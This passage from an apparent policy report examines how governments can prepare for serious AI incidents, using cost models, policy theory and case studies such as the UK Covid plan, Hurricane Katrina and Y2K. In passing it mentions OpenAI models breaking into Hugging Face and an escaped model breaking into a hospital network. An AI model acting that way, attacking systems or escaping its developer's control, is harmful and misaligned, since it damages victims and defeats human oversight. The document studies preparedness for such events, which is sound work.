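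Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know that a solution exists. A draft can therefore help prolong the opportunity to act. Planners can also keep a draft until politics change. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, expect some measures that now look infeasible or unnecessary to seem urgent and obvious in hindsight.

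The plan a government adopts is not necessarily the best one. Kingdon borrowed from a theory of organisations in which people with a favourite solution look for a problem to attach it to. An official with an old draft may push it through because it is ready, even if it doesn't fit the problem. Companies have drafts too. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites work by Khanal and colleagues, who call large technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote problems, offer solutions and lobby for them all at once. A government without its own draft may well adopt a company's.

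A crisis may also fail to create an opportunity for policy change. Signé cites Thomas Birkland, who found that a crisis's effect depends partly on how clear the causes and harms are and whether organised groups are ready to campaign. The causes and harms of AI incidents are often unclear, since it can take weeks to establish what a model did and why.

The theory is also hard to test. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 applications of the theory between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, but worry that its flexibility makes causes hard to identify. A researcher who already knows that a law passed can usually find three streams leading up to it. Kingdon's narrower point about timing is hard to dispute, because legislators can't vote for a detailed measure until someone has written it.

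### A simple cost model

Suppose a standing body costs 60 million dollars a year, and a serious AI incident would cost the country 10 billion dollars if the government improvised. Suppose also that the body's plan would cut that loss by a tenth, or 1 billion dollars. If the incident is a blackout that costs 500 million dollars a day for 20 days, the plan would have to restore power two days sooner to save that much. These numbers are illustrative.

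The body pays for itself if the yearly chance of the incident is above 6 percent, because that chance multiplied by the 1 billion dollars saved then exceeds 60 million dollars. If the plan has an even chance of fitting the incident that occurs, the expected saving halves and the threshold rises to 12 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Loss if officials improvise | Share of loss the plan saves | Chance that the plan fits | Break-even yearly chance |
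|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | Certain | 6% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 50% | 12% |
| $10 billion | 2% | Certain | 30% |
| $1 billion | 10% | Certain | 60% |
| $100 billion | 10% | Certain | 0.6% |

The model leaves out false alarms. If having a plan adds a 10 percent yearly chance of a needless shutdown costing 200 million dollars, the expected cost rises by 20 million dollars a year and the basic threshold rises from 6 to 8 percent. The model also counts only one kind of event. If the same staff would save as much in any of three unrelated incidents, each with a 2 percent yearly chance, the body breaks even at the original 6 percent threshold.

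An October 2025 RAND report also works backwards from costs. It examines what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify spending on each. Prevention can be added to the same model. At a 6 percent yearly chance, the plan saves 60 million dollars a year on average. A preventive rule that halved the chance would save 300 million dollars a year, so it could cost five times as much as the planning body and still break even. But with the chance cut to 3 percent, the planning body would no longer pay for itself on these numbers. The model gives no general reason to prefer plans to rules. A government might still choose the plan because it is unsure the rule would work or can't get it passed.

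The size of the loss matters just as much. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes scenarios that Jackson and David Frelinger built in 2025 from comparisons with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The losses in these scenarios range from millions of dollars to billions or more. A plan that reduced a $100 million loss by a tenth would save $10 million, so the body would cost more than it saved even if the incident happened every year. To justify its budget, the body would have to reduce losses from large incidents or from many small ones.

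Counting lives can greatly change how much it makes sense to spend on reducing AI risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones, starts from the roughly 10 million dollars at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's output per head. Jones concludes that spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce the danger could be justified if it falls within the next two decades. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that "You don't have to believe the probability is 90%" before acting.

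For 340 million Americans, avoiding that 1 percent risk would be worth 34 trillion dollars. The planning body would cost 1.2 billion dollars over 20 years, so it would need to remove only about one part in 28,000 of the risk to justify its cost. Nobody could measure an effect that small, and almost any AI safety office could claim to have achieved it. Jones's figures are a good reason to take the danger seriously, but a finance ministry can't use them to judge whether a particular plan is any good.

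The yearly chance of a catastrophe is the hardest number to estimate. *Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes this both to a shortage of data and to the fact that, with frontier AI, nobody can list all the events that would need probabilities. It recommends inventing plausible catastrophes in a structured way and then having analysts estimate their losses and likelihoods.

The United States already does something like this for terrorism. AI Frontiers, an online publication, describes how a federal insurance programme requires insurers to work through attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb packed with radioactive caesium in Atlanta. Such exercises help most with estimating the size of the loss. When estimating the yearly chance of such an event, a government may only be able to judge whether a figure like 6 percent seems too high or too low, so it would be risky to make a budget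 depend on the exact figure.

### Anticipation or resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that governments try too hard to foresee dangers. He called this anticipation and contrasted it with resilience, the ability to cope with unpredicted dangers and learn from them. Many predicted dangers never arrive, and some of the worst ones are surprises. Money spent on wrong guesses is then unavailable when a surprise comes. People also learn what is safe by trying things, so a government that prevents every risky trial gives up that knowledge.

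This objection is strong against a 200-page playbook for one attack. It is much weaker against the vetted staff and the backup network from the earlier example, because officials could use them against a hacker, an escaped model or a solar storm. Both are resilience in Wildavsky's sense, but putting the staff in place takes nine months and building the network takes two years, so preferring resilience is no reason to start late. People also have to survive their mistakes to learn from them, so Wildavsky's approach is a better guide to small accidents than to an engineered pandemic.

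Jackson assumes that AI accidents will become routine, and therefore argues for resilience. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that complex, tightly connected systems produce some accidents no matter what safety devices people add. In Jackson's illustration, a country that gets advanced AI second, but loses 5 percent less to accidents, eventually overtakes the country that got it first. This result depends on losses from accidents that are nearly as large as the benefits, or larger. If the losses are small, the early lead matters more.

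Jackson would also spread the work among individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and local governments. This answers part of Wildavsky's worry, because a central office that guesses wrong does less damage when others have prepared in their own way. The office can still do jobs that a hospital or water company can't, such as getting clearances for staff or ordering a server company to act.

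### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can cheaply change how it develops but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

A contingency plan avoids part of the dilemma because officials can draft a measure while the technology is new and apply it only when they know more. But the plan doesn't stop people from becoming dependent on the technology in the meantime. Suppose officials draft an order to switch off a model that ten hospitals use to schedule operations. If four thousand hospitals use it by the time the trigger is met, a minister can sign the order just as quickly, but far more patients will lose their operations.

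Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can later reverse. In the hospital case, that means making sure staff can still schedule operations without the model, and paying for the practice this takes. The plan also needs a preventive rule here, because hospitals under pressure to save money are unlikely to keep a backup system voluntarily.

### Waiting for evidence

Egan and colleagues think that waiting for evidence would be "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because effective mitigations take time to develop. Many people who accept that AI could be dangerous still want governments to wait, because early rules rest on projections and a mistaken rule can hold back useful products for years. Egan and colleagues share this concern. They add that a disaster could turn the public against AI altogether, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy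 for decades. If so, supporters of rapid AI development have their own reason to want a plan.

How much evidence a government needs should depend on what it plans to do. Banning a product that millions of people use requires strong evidence. Paying lawyers to draft an order requires very little, because the government wastes only a few salaries if the danger never appears. The harder cases lie in between, such as a communications network that takes two years to build and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The lead-time rule at least shows that a government waiting for convincing evidence won't have the network in time if that evidence first arrives with the three-week warning.

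Someone also has to collect the evidence. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit organisation, held expert discussions about red lines for AI, meaning thresholds of unacceptable risk, and about preparing for serious incidents. It concluded that monitoring and response systems can supply the evidence governments need to set, refine and enforce those red lines. A person who sincerely wants to wait for evidence should therefore support building the monitoring system now, because without it a government could wait for years and be no better informed.

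### Whether controls can work at all

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, calls all attempts to control these models "futile", including export controls, kill switches, blocked queries and limits on who may use a model. He argues that most controls stop at national borders and don't reach models people run on their own machines, and that any American technical lead is now only a few months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model that rivals the American ones, is free for anyone to download. The Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's results in finding software flaws by using a smaller, cheaper model with more elaborate supporting software.

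A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. This would stop an attack that depended on that model, so "futile" goes too far. But Schneier is right about downloadable models, which the developer can't switch off. A playbook whose only step is to call the developer would be useless against an attack that used one.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes a more gradual process. Once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more people find it worth acquiring. In this model, controls weaken over time as more people try to get around them. A control might still give a government a few more months, which are most useful if the government is already preparing other measures. In the power-grid example, where staff need nine months, four extra months would be enough for a government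 that had started recruiting five months earlier, but not for one that had yet to start.

Schneier instead proposes giving defenders the best AI available and having the US government make clear that it won't ban models with strong hacking skills. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to analyse the attack because their developers had blocked such work, so it used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The incident is as good an argument for planning as it is against some controls. A government could agree with developers beforehand on how the victim of an attack gets emergency access, who verifies the victim's identity, and how quickly. Otherwise, the victim would have to convince people who don't know it, on the day of the attack, that it is not the attacker.

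### Policy made in crises

Smith and colleagues at RAND judge that the US government is unlikely to deal with artificial general intelligence mainly through rules made in advance. They use the term for AI that might match people at every intellectual task, though they note that its definition is contested. They think its effects could be very large but are too uncertain for such rules, so policy will more likely develop in response to crises and incidents. The government can still prepare, they think, by drafting contingency plans.

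This is a judgement about politics, and the American record in 2026 mostly fits it. Experts were also doubtful about early action. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US specialists to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds, and found limited optimism about what was feasible. The specialists answered in January and February 2025, before the events that have since pushed AI up the political agenda, so their answers may be out of date.

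If RAND is right, planners should spend less effort on rules that need a majority now and more on measures that officials can use under existing law. They can keep the other rules as draft bills, but legislators may pass a draft bill only after the harm it was meant to prevent. That is too late for a model whose weights are already public. Governments that expect to make policy in crises therefore still need to identify the few rules that work only if passed early, and try to pass those first.

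## Whether advance plans worked in past emergencies, and why governments neglect them

Governments had plans for several of the worst emergencies of the past 25 years, and investigators have since compared some of those plans with what happened. Britain had planned for the wrong kind of pandemic. Officials in Louisiana had rehearsed their response to a hurricane much like the one that flooded New Orleans a year later, but by then they hadn't finished the work the rehearsal had shown was needed.

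### The UK's influenza plan

Before 2020, many people in Britain and abroad thought the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Influenza had topped the official risk register since 2008, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and the government had a pandemic strategy dating from 2011. By June 2023, official figures linked more than 225,000 UK deaths to Covid-19.

Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel witnesses to give evidence. Her *Module 1 report* (2024), the inquiry's first, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The 2011 strategy, which officials dropped almost as soon as they needed it, was mainly about coping with an influenza virus that had already spread, and included little on how to stop the spread. Planners had not allowed for a virus that people pass on without feeling ill. Containing one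 means testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating them, and the UK had no system for this that it could expand quickly.

Hallett accepts that influenza was the biggest predictable threat from disease, but she criticises planners for focusing on it to the exclusion of everything else. Before Covid-19, coronaviruses had caused three of the four large outbreaks since 2000 that didn't become pandemics, and one expert told the Inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet". So planners needed to prepare for more than one kind of virus, but they didn't need to foresee Covid-19 itself. Hallett also agrees with experts that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully ready for an unknown disease on this scale.

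In October 2016, about 950 people from government, the health service and local emergency groups spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The final report warned that the UK's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Peters reported in The MJ, a magazine for council managers, that the Inquiry heard central government then kept the lessons secret from local government. Yet councils would have had to carry out much of any response.

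By 2019 the follow-up work was two years late, and it slipped further when officials turned to planning for shortages after a no-deal Brexit, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. The Brexit planning had some value in the pandemic, though. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the Inquiry that it had taught officials enough about medicine supplies to keep intensive-care units from running out of drugs. Hancock had a reason to defend the decision, but his claim is plausible, because a list of who makes each drug and where the stocks are is useful in almost any emergency.

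Britain had many permanent bodies for emergencies before Covid-19. The Cabinet Office had run a civil contingencies secretariat since 2001, and it shared the work with many other organisations. People at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearings called the Inquiry's charts of them "spaghetti diagrams". In the Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett named a single independent body, created by law, as her most important recommendation. She also wants a much simpler system around it. Without that, the new body would just add another organisation to an already complicated system.

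Hallett thinks better preparation might have reduced the harm to people and the financial cost, but doesn't estimate how much. South Korea is a rough comparison. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, it changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In late January 2020, when the country had four confirmed cases, officials asked companies to develop a Covid-19 test, and approved the first one about a week later. By the end of that year South Korea had reported about 900 deaths and the UK more than 70,000. The countries differed in many other ways, including how strictly they controlled their borders, so the gap can't be due to early testing alone.

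### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina is a harder case for supporters of planning, because planners had anticipated this kind of disaster. In July 2004, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for a week-long exercise in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. About 300 federal, state and local officials worked through a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam, which pushed water over the levees of New Orleans, forced more than a million people to leave and killed over 60,000. The officials began drafting a response plan during the exercise.

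Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 percent of the city and killed between 1,400 and 1,800 people across the region, depending on the count. The main physical difference from Pam was that several floodwalls collapsed, whereas the exercise had assumed only that water would flow over them.

Officials at the Pam exercise knew that roughly 100,000 residents had no car. Louisiana's emergency plan of April 2005 made the state transport department responsible for moving them. The department's head later told Senate investigators that it had made no arrangements because he didn't think this was its job. FEMA had also put off follow-up workshops, in one case because of about $15,000 in travel costs. After the flood, tens of thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome and the convention centre for buses.

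Other parts of the response went better. Doctors used a system of temporary medical sites they had worked out during Pam, and rescue crews followed its method of dropping people on the nearest dry ground and going back for more. About a million people drove out before the storm hit. The state had redesigned its evacuation traffic plan after huge jams during a real storm, Hurricane Ivan, in September 2004.

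So the parts that officials had finished worked better than the parts they had only discussed. Because the same storm tested both, this suggests that finishing the work helped, but officials may have finished the easier jobs first. They were also focused on other threats. Mengesha and colleagues note that of 15 national planning scenarios the federal government drew up in those years, 12 were about terrorism.

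### The Year 2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read "00" as 1900 and miscalculated an age, a debt or a maintenance date. Governments and companies spent perhaps 300 billion dollars worldwide on repairs before 1 January 2000 (nobody kept exact accounts), and almost no serious failures followed.

Either the repairs worked or the danger was never very large, and some evidence supports each explanation. Engineers who set the clocks forward on test systems found real faults, and some of the faults they missed did harm. A computer at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong assessments of the risk of Down's syndrome.

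But countries such as Italy and Russia, which spent much less, had few serious failures, as did many small businesses that did nothing. In 2005 the Australian economist John Quiggin used such comparisons to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke. Defenders of the effort reply that the low spenders depended less on computers and could install repairs that others had already paid for.

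Low spenders are the nearest thing to a control group here, and comparing them with high spenders suggests that the last part of the spending achieved very little. The test results suggest that the first part did a good deal more. The episode is also weak evidence about contingency plans, because most of the money went on prevention and few people had to use their plans.

If a planning body tests a system before and after a repair and keeps the records, as the Year 2000 engineers did, it can later show what the repair prevented. AI planners will find this harder, because the engineers knew the exact date and cause of their threat, and it did not adapt to their defences.

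### Three crises in Chatham House's study

In March 2026 Chatham House, a London think tank, published a study of what governments could learn about AI from earlier crises. It compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19, and concluded that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones.

The 2008 financial crisis is the best example of preparation helping governments respond. Central banks and finance ministries already had staff, legal powers and a shared understanding of how bank failures spread, so they could quickly lend money, guarantee deposits and rescue banks. Afterwards, governments built the Financial Stability Board out of an older forum and tightened bank rules through the Dodd-Frank Act and the Basel III agreement. Chatham House calls the response a success but says that critics disagree and that poorer countries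 had little say in the rules that followed.

The US government created its large 2008 bank rescue programme almost from nothing, but officials did have a draft. In April 2008, Treasury officials wrote a memo, nicknamed "Break the Glass", on how the state might buy bad mortgage assets or put money directly into banks. Lehman Brothers failed in mid-September. Congress voted down a rescue bill, then passed one worth 700 billion dollars on 3 October. The draft helped officials move fast, but they still had to change course within weeks. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy mortgage assets, and soon used much of it to buy shares in banks instead.

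Britain's health department had a plan for an attack like WannaCry, but the National Audit Office later found that it had never tested the plan with local organisations. WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted more than a third of National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England and cost the NHS 92 million pounds. Some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice came too late. The attackers used a known flaw, so organisations that had installed the available fix were safe. Private firms and the UK's new National Cyber Security Centre led the early response, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain that the program checked.

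Covid-19 is the study's example of improvisation. The World Health Organization (WHO) could declare an emergency and give advice but couldn't enforce anything. National governments acted independently and disagreed about where the virus came from and whom to blame. In Chatham House's view, such arguments make lasting cooperation much less likely. AI incidents are often just as hard to explain and could easily produce similar arguments.

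The study mainly examines whether good international rules followed each crisis, not whether a plan reduced the harm. Its three cases, chosen for their differences, also can't establish a general pattern. Still, its main finding fits what happened in the United States in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used a 2018 law to shut off Fable 5. Chatham House recommends that governments draft AI agreements before a crisis so that they have something to activate.

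### Whether preparedness scores predicted Covid-19 deaths

The pandemic also let researchers compare many countries. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their international commitments and broader weaknesses such as political instability. If preparedness saved lives, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths.

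Early studies found the reverse. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to report slightly more deaths per million people. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Reported deaths are a poor basis for comparison, however, because countries with good laboratories and records record a larger share of their Covid-19 deaths. By the end of 2021, governments had reported 5.94 million Covid-19 deaths, while *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) estimated the true toll at about 18.2 million, based on deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times (excess deaths). Countries with high scores also tend to be rich and to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far deadlier for old people.

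Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, then divided each country's figure by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at American rates:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US death rate × number of people)

The invented example below shows how much this matters. It assumes reference death rates of 1 per 1,000 for people under 65 and 15 per 1,000 for people 65 and over.

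| | Older, richer country | Younger, poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share aged 65 or over | 20% | 5% |
| Reported deaths | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Excess deaths | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Deaths expected at reference rates | 38,000 | 17,000 |
| Ratio | 0.79 | 1.76 |

The richer country looks ten times worse when measured by reported deaths, but the two countries are equal on excess deaths, and the poorer one did more than twice as badly after accounting for age.

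In the real data, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment, too weak to distinguish from zero, and −0.39 after it. With national income held constant, each five extra points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. A 2024 analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, finds the same shift when it corrects reported deaths. The association was slightly positive at first, close to zero after a correction for missing data, and negative after a further correction for age.

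Ledesma and colleagues go too far in taking their result as confirmation that preparing before a pandemic reduces deaths, because the result depends on whose death estimates are used. Their excess-death figures came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, and the association disappeared when they used estimates from WHO or The Economist. Many low-scoring countries lack reliable death records, so every group has to estimate their deaths with a statistical model. The institute's estimates for these countries are generally two to three times WHO's. If the institute's estimates are too high, some of the apparent benefit of preparedness comes from its model, but the benefit may be real if WHO's are too low. A study of bodies in Zambia found about ten times as many Covid-19 deaths as the official count, which gives some support to the higher figures.

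The association could also reflect wealth and good government. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, higher preparedness scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. This doesn't show that preparedness is useless, because a real effect is harder to detect in smaller groups. But it suggests that much of the overall pattern came from differences between richer and poorer countries.

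Timing and geography also changed the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger EU countries and the UK, higher scores were associated with more deaths early in the pandemic, had no relationship with deaths by the end of 2020, and were associated with fewer deaths by July 2021. For islands, the New Zealand-based Public Health Communication Centre reports no meaningful relationship. One likely reason is that islands can close their borders more easily, whatever their score.

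The index's component scores are more useful to planners than its total. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, general government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio, compared with −0.27 for emergency planning. The correlation for exercising those plans was −0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero. The United States had the highest overall score, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries had a lower death ratio. Several of the study's researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped build the index, and they note that it is an inventory of resources and plans that was never meant to forecast performance. An AI preparedness index would probably have the same weakness.

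### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke gave a harsher explanation for failed plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He argued that organisations often write plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle, because regulators or the public expect them to look in control. He called these plans "fantasy documents", though the people who write them may sincerely believe in them. The writers often make an unfamiliar disaster seem manageable by treating it as a bigger version of a familiar one.

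During the Cold War, US postal officials planned to keep delivering mail after a nuclear war, with change-of-address cards for the survivors. In Alaska, the oil companies' consortium Alyeska had a plan to get equipment to a tanker spill within about five hours. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the consortium's response barge was out of service, and the equipment took about 14 hours to arrive. Regulators had accepted the plan, and tankers had kept sailing partly because of it. A plan that would not work in practice can therefore be worse than no plan, because it makes a risk look smaller than it is.

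Clarke chose extreme cases, and it is easy to call a plan a fantasy after it has failed in a disaster. His idea is more useful as a set of checks that outsiders can run on a plan before a disaster.

| Question to ask | In a usable plan | A case where this was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Do the staff and equipment exist? | Someone has counted them recently and checked that they work | Alyeska's barge; the UK's missing test-and-trace system |
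| Has each job got an owner? | The person responsible knows about the job and has accepted it | Louisiana's transport department in 2005 |
| Have the people who must act seen the plan? | Local staff have read it and practised their part | UK councils after Cygnus; NHS trusts before WannaCry |
| Does anyone fix the faults that exercises reveal? | Each fault has a deadline, a budget and a public record | Cygnus; the follow-up to Hurricane Pam |
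| Does it work if the event is somewhat different? | Planners have tried it against several versions of the threat | The UK's 2011 influenza strategy |
| Are its limits clear? | It lists what the government could not do | The plan for mail after a nuclear war |

A polished document can fail all of these checks. For example, an AI playbook with the instruction "isolate affected servers" fails the first check if nobody at the agency knows how to find those servers.

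The checks come from a handful of failures, so they may be incomplete. The weak result for exercises in the Covid-19 data is another reason for caution, although the index recorded only whether countries held exercises and published information about them, not whether anyone fixed what went wrong.

### Why governments neglect preparation

Most of these failures involved work that had been identified but not finished. Elections may be part of the reason. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared the vote share of the president's party in each county with federal spending there over the previous three years on disaster relief (such as payments to farmers for lost crops) and preparedness (such as flood control). The study covered nearly all of the 3,141 US counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

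The analysis adjusted for counties that always favour one party and for years that are bad for whichever party is in power, so its results depend on how spending and votes changed within a county compared with the national pattern. Raising relief from 1 dollar to 10 dollars per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. On average, the government spent 3.05 billion dollars a year on relief and 195 million on preparedness.

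Healy and Malhotra also found that 1 percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105 percent less disaster damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged 47 billion dollars a cycle, so an extra 6.7 million dollars of spending corresponded to a saving of about 49.4 million dollars, or 7.37 dollars per dollar spent. Including savings in later cycles, and allowing for interest and for projects wearing out, they estimated a total saving of about 15 dollars per dollar spent.

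People often quote the 15 dollars without mentioning that it is an imprecise average. The researchers say that the next project would save somewhat less than the average, because governments may already have paid for the most urgent ones. The standard error implies a range from roughly 3 to 27 dollars.

The most important limit of this finding for AI planners is that it may not apply to response plans. Healy and Malhotra looked separately at spending meant to improve disaster response, including training for emergency workers and grants for contingency planning. They found no clear effect on damage and concluded that other kinds of preparedness, such as flood protection, produced the savings. Their measure covered damage to property and crops, so it would miss lives saved by a faster response. Even so, the 15 dollars is mainly evidence for prevention and isn't a sound estimate of the return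 on a playbook.

The finding about votes is also limited to presidential elections and natural disasters. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, brought no more votes than preparedness did. People may simply respond more to a cheque than to a public service, whether the service comes before or after a disaster.

More recent work suggests that voters do want prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2026) reports surveys in which most people supported it, even if it meant higher taxes or less disaster relief, and election results consistent with those answers. Short, one of the researchers, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties back it and officials explain why it is needed. But legislators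 typically assume that the public prefers relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which draws on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor.

Both sets of findings could be true. People in a survey learn about a prevention policy before they answer questions about it. In an ordinary election, most voters never hear that a new wall held back a flood, and they can't see what would have happened without it. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that even fully rational voters may keep re-electing politicians who spend too little on prevention. In the model, only the politicians know their own motives. A voter who sees a new flood wall can't be sure whether the mayor wanted to protect the town or to help a friend in construction.

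This problem is likely to be worse for AI preparedness. People can at least see a flood wall, but much of an AI response plan will be secret, and few voters can judge whether it is any good.

### What a standing body can do about neglect

A standing body can't make voters reward governments for preventing disasters, but it can make neglect easier to see by keeping a public list of the faults that exercises reveal and who has failed to fix them. Journalists and opposition politicians can then ask about those failures. Hallett recommended that each UK government publish its findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six months. Had ministers done this after Cygnus, councils would have known by early 2017 what needed fixing. Some AI plans will have to stay secret, but a body can usually publish how many fixes are overdue without describing the faults.

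A disaster may make new policies easier to pass, so a government can also keep a costed list of measures ready to add to an emergency spending bill. For years, US federal grants for reducing future disaster damage went mainly to places that had just had a disaster, when relief money was already being paid out. Measures with everyday uses are easier to defend in years without a disaster. For example, a hospital's ability to restore its records after an AI attack is also useful after an ordinary computer failure.

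A permanent staff gives only limited protection against distraction. In Britain, ministers moved officials from pandemic work to Brexit because Brexit had a deadline. A body with its own legal duties can object to such a transfer more effectively than a team inside a ministry, but the legislature still sets the body's budget and can abolish it. In the United States, the White House created an office for pandemic threats after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. In 2018, less than two years before Covid-19, it merged the office into another part of the National Security Council.

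The body may also exaggerate, because its funding depends on people taking the threat seriously. Hallett warns that even honest monitoring produces more false alarms as it improves, and people who have heard several may ignore the next one. Outside reviewers can help by checking the body's past warnings against what happened.

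## Choosing what to prepare for when forecasts are unreliable

No standing body has the staff to write a playbook for every danger AI might pose, so someone has to decide which ones come first. Officials in most governments estimate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, then prepare for the ones that score highest. Researchers call this "predict-then-act". The main alternative is "monitor-and-adapt", in which planners look for measures that would help in many possible futures and revise their plans as they learn which one is developing.

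### How the UK ranks its risks

The UK is a good example of the first approach because its government publishes much of its method. Officials keep a classified National Security Risk Assessment and release a public version of it. The latest public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 87 separate risks, from heatwaves to attacks on space systems, and eight linked scenarios.

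Officials in the lead department for each risk write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario's likelihood and impact, and panels of experts review the scores. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the likelihood score has five bands, from under 0.2 percent to over 25 percent. The impact score runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services. Officials give a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a catastrophic impact.

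The scores can affect how much planning a risk gets. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an older, undated guide to the method for officials. According to the guide, risks in the red part of the grid would probably need their own plans, while a general plan for common consequences, such as power cuts or mass casualties, might be enough for the others.

Ranking works well for floods and storms, where officials have long records. It also makes departments defend their priorities on a common scale. Besides ranking risks, the UK keeps national stockpiles and expert teams that are useful in many emergencies. But ranking can only draw attention to events that are already on the list.

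### Why sudden AI crises can miss the list

Officials assess malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, over the next two years and other risks over the next five. The older guide used two years for all risks. According to the current guide, malicious risks get the shorter period because they change faster, but a short period can hide a growing threat.

Suppose the chance of a certain kind of attack is 0.05 percent this year and doubles every year. The chance of at least one attack is about 0.15 percent over two years, which is in the lowest band. Over five years it is about 1.5 percent, in the middle band, and over ten years about 43 percent, in the highest. A department using the two-year figure would see little reason to start building a backup communications network that takes two years to complete. If it waited until the score rose, it would probably finish the network too late.

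In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the astronomer and peer Martin Rees objected that two-year likelihoods are not enough for threats that rise every year, such as engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks.

Under the older guide, officials also generally left an event out unless they had evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year. The exception was an attack that someone had the intent and capability to carry out, and to which the UK was vulnerable. Mengesha and colleagues treat this minimum as still in force, although the 2026 guide mentions only a lowest likelihood band, which covers anything under 0.2 percent.

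The guide also let officials set a risk aside when they had too little evidence to assess it, which is probably a bigger obstacle for AI than the probability floor. A forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance this year already puts it a hundred times above the floor, but loss of control could easily be set aside for lack of evidence. Loss of control also fits badly into the register's two categories, because an escaped model that breaks into a hospital network is both an accident by its developer and an attack on the hospital.

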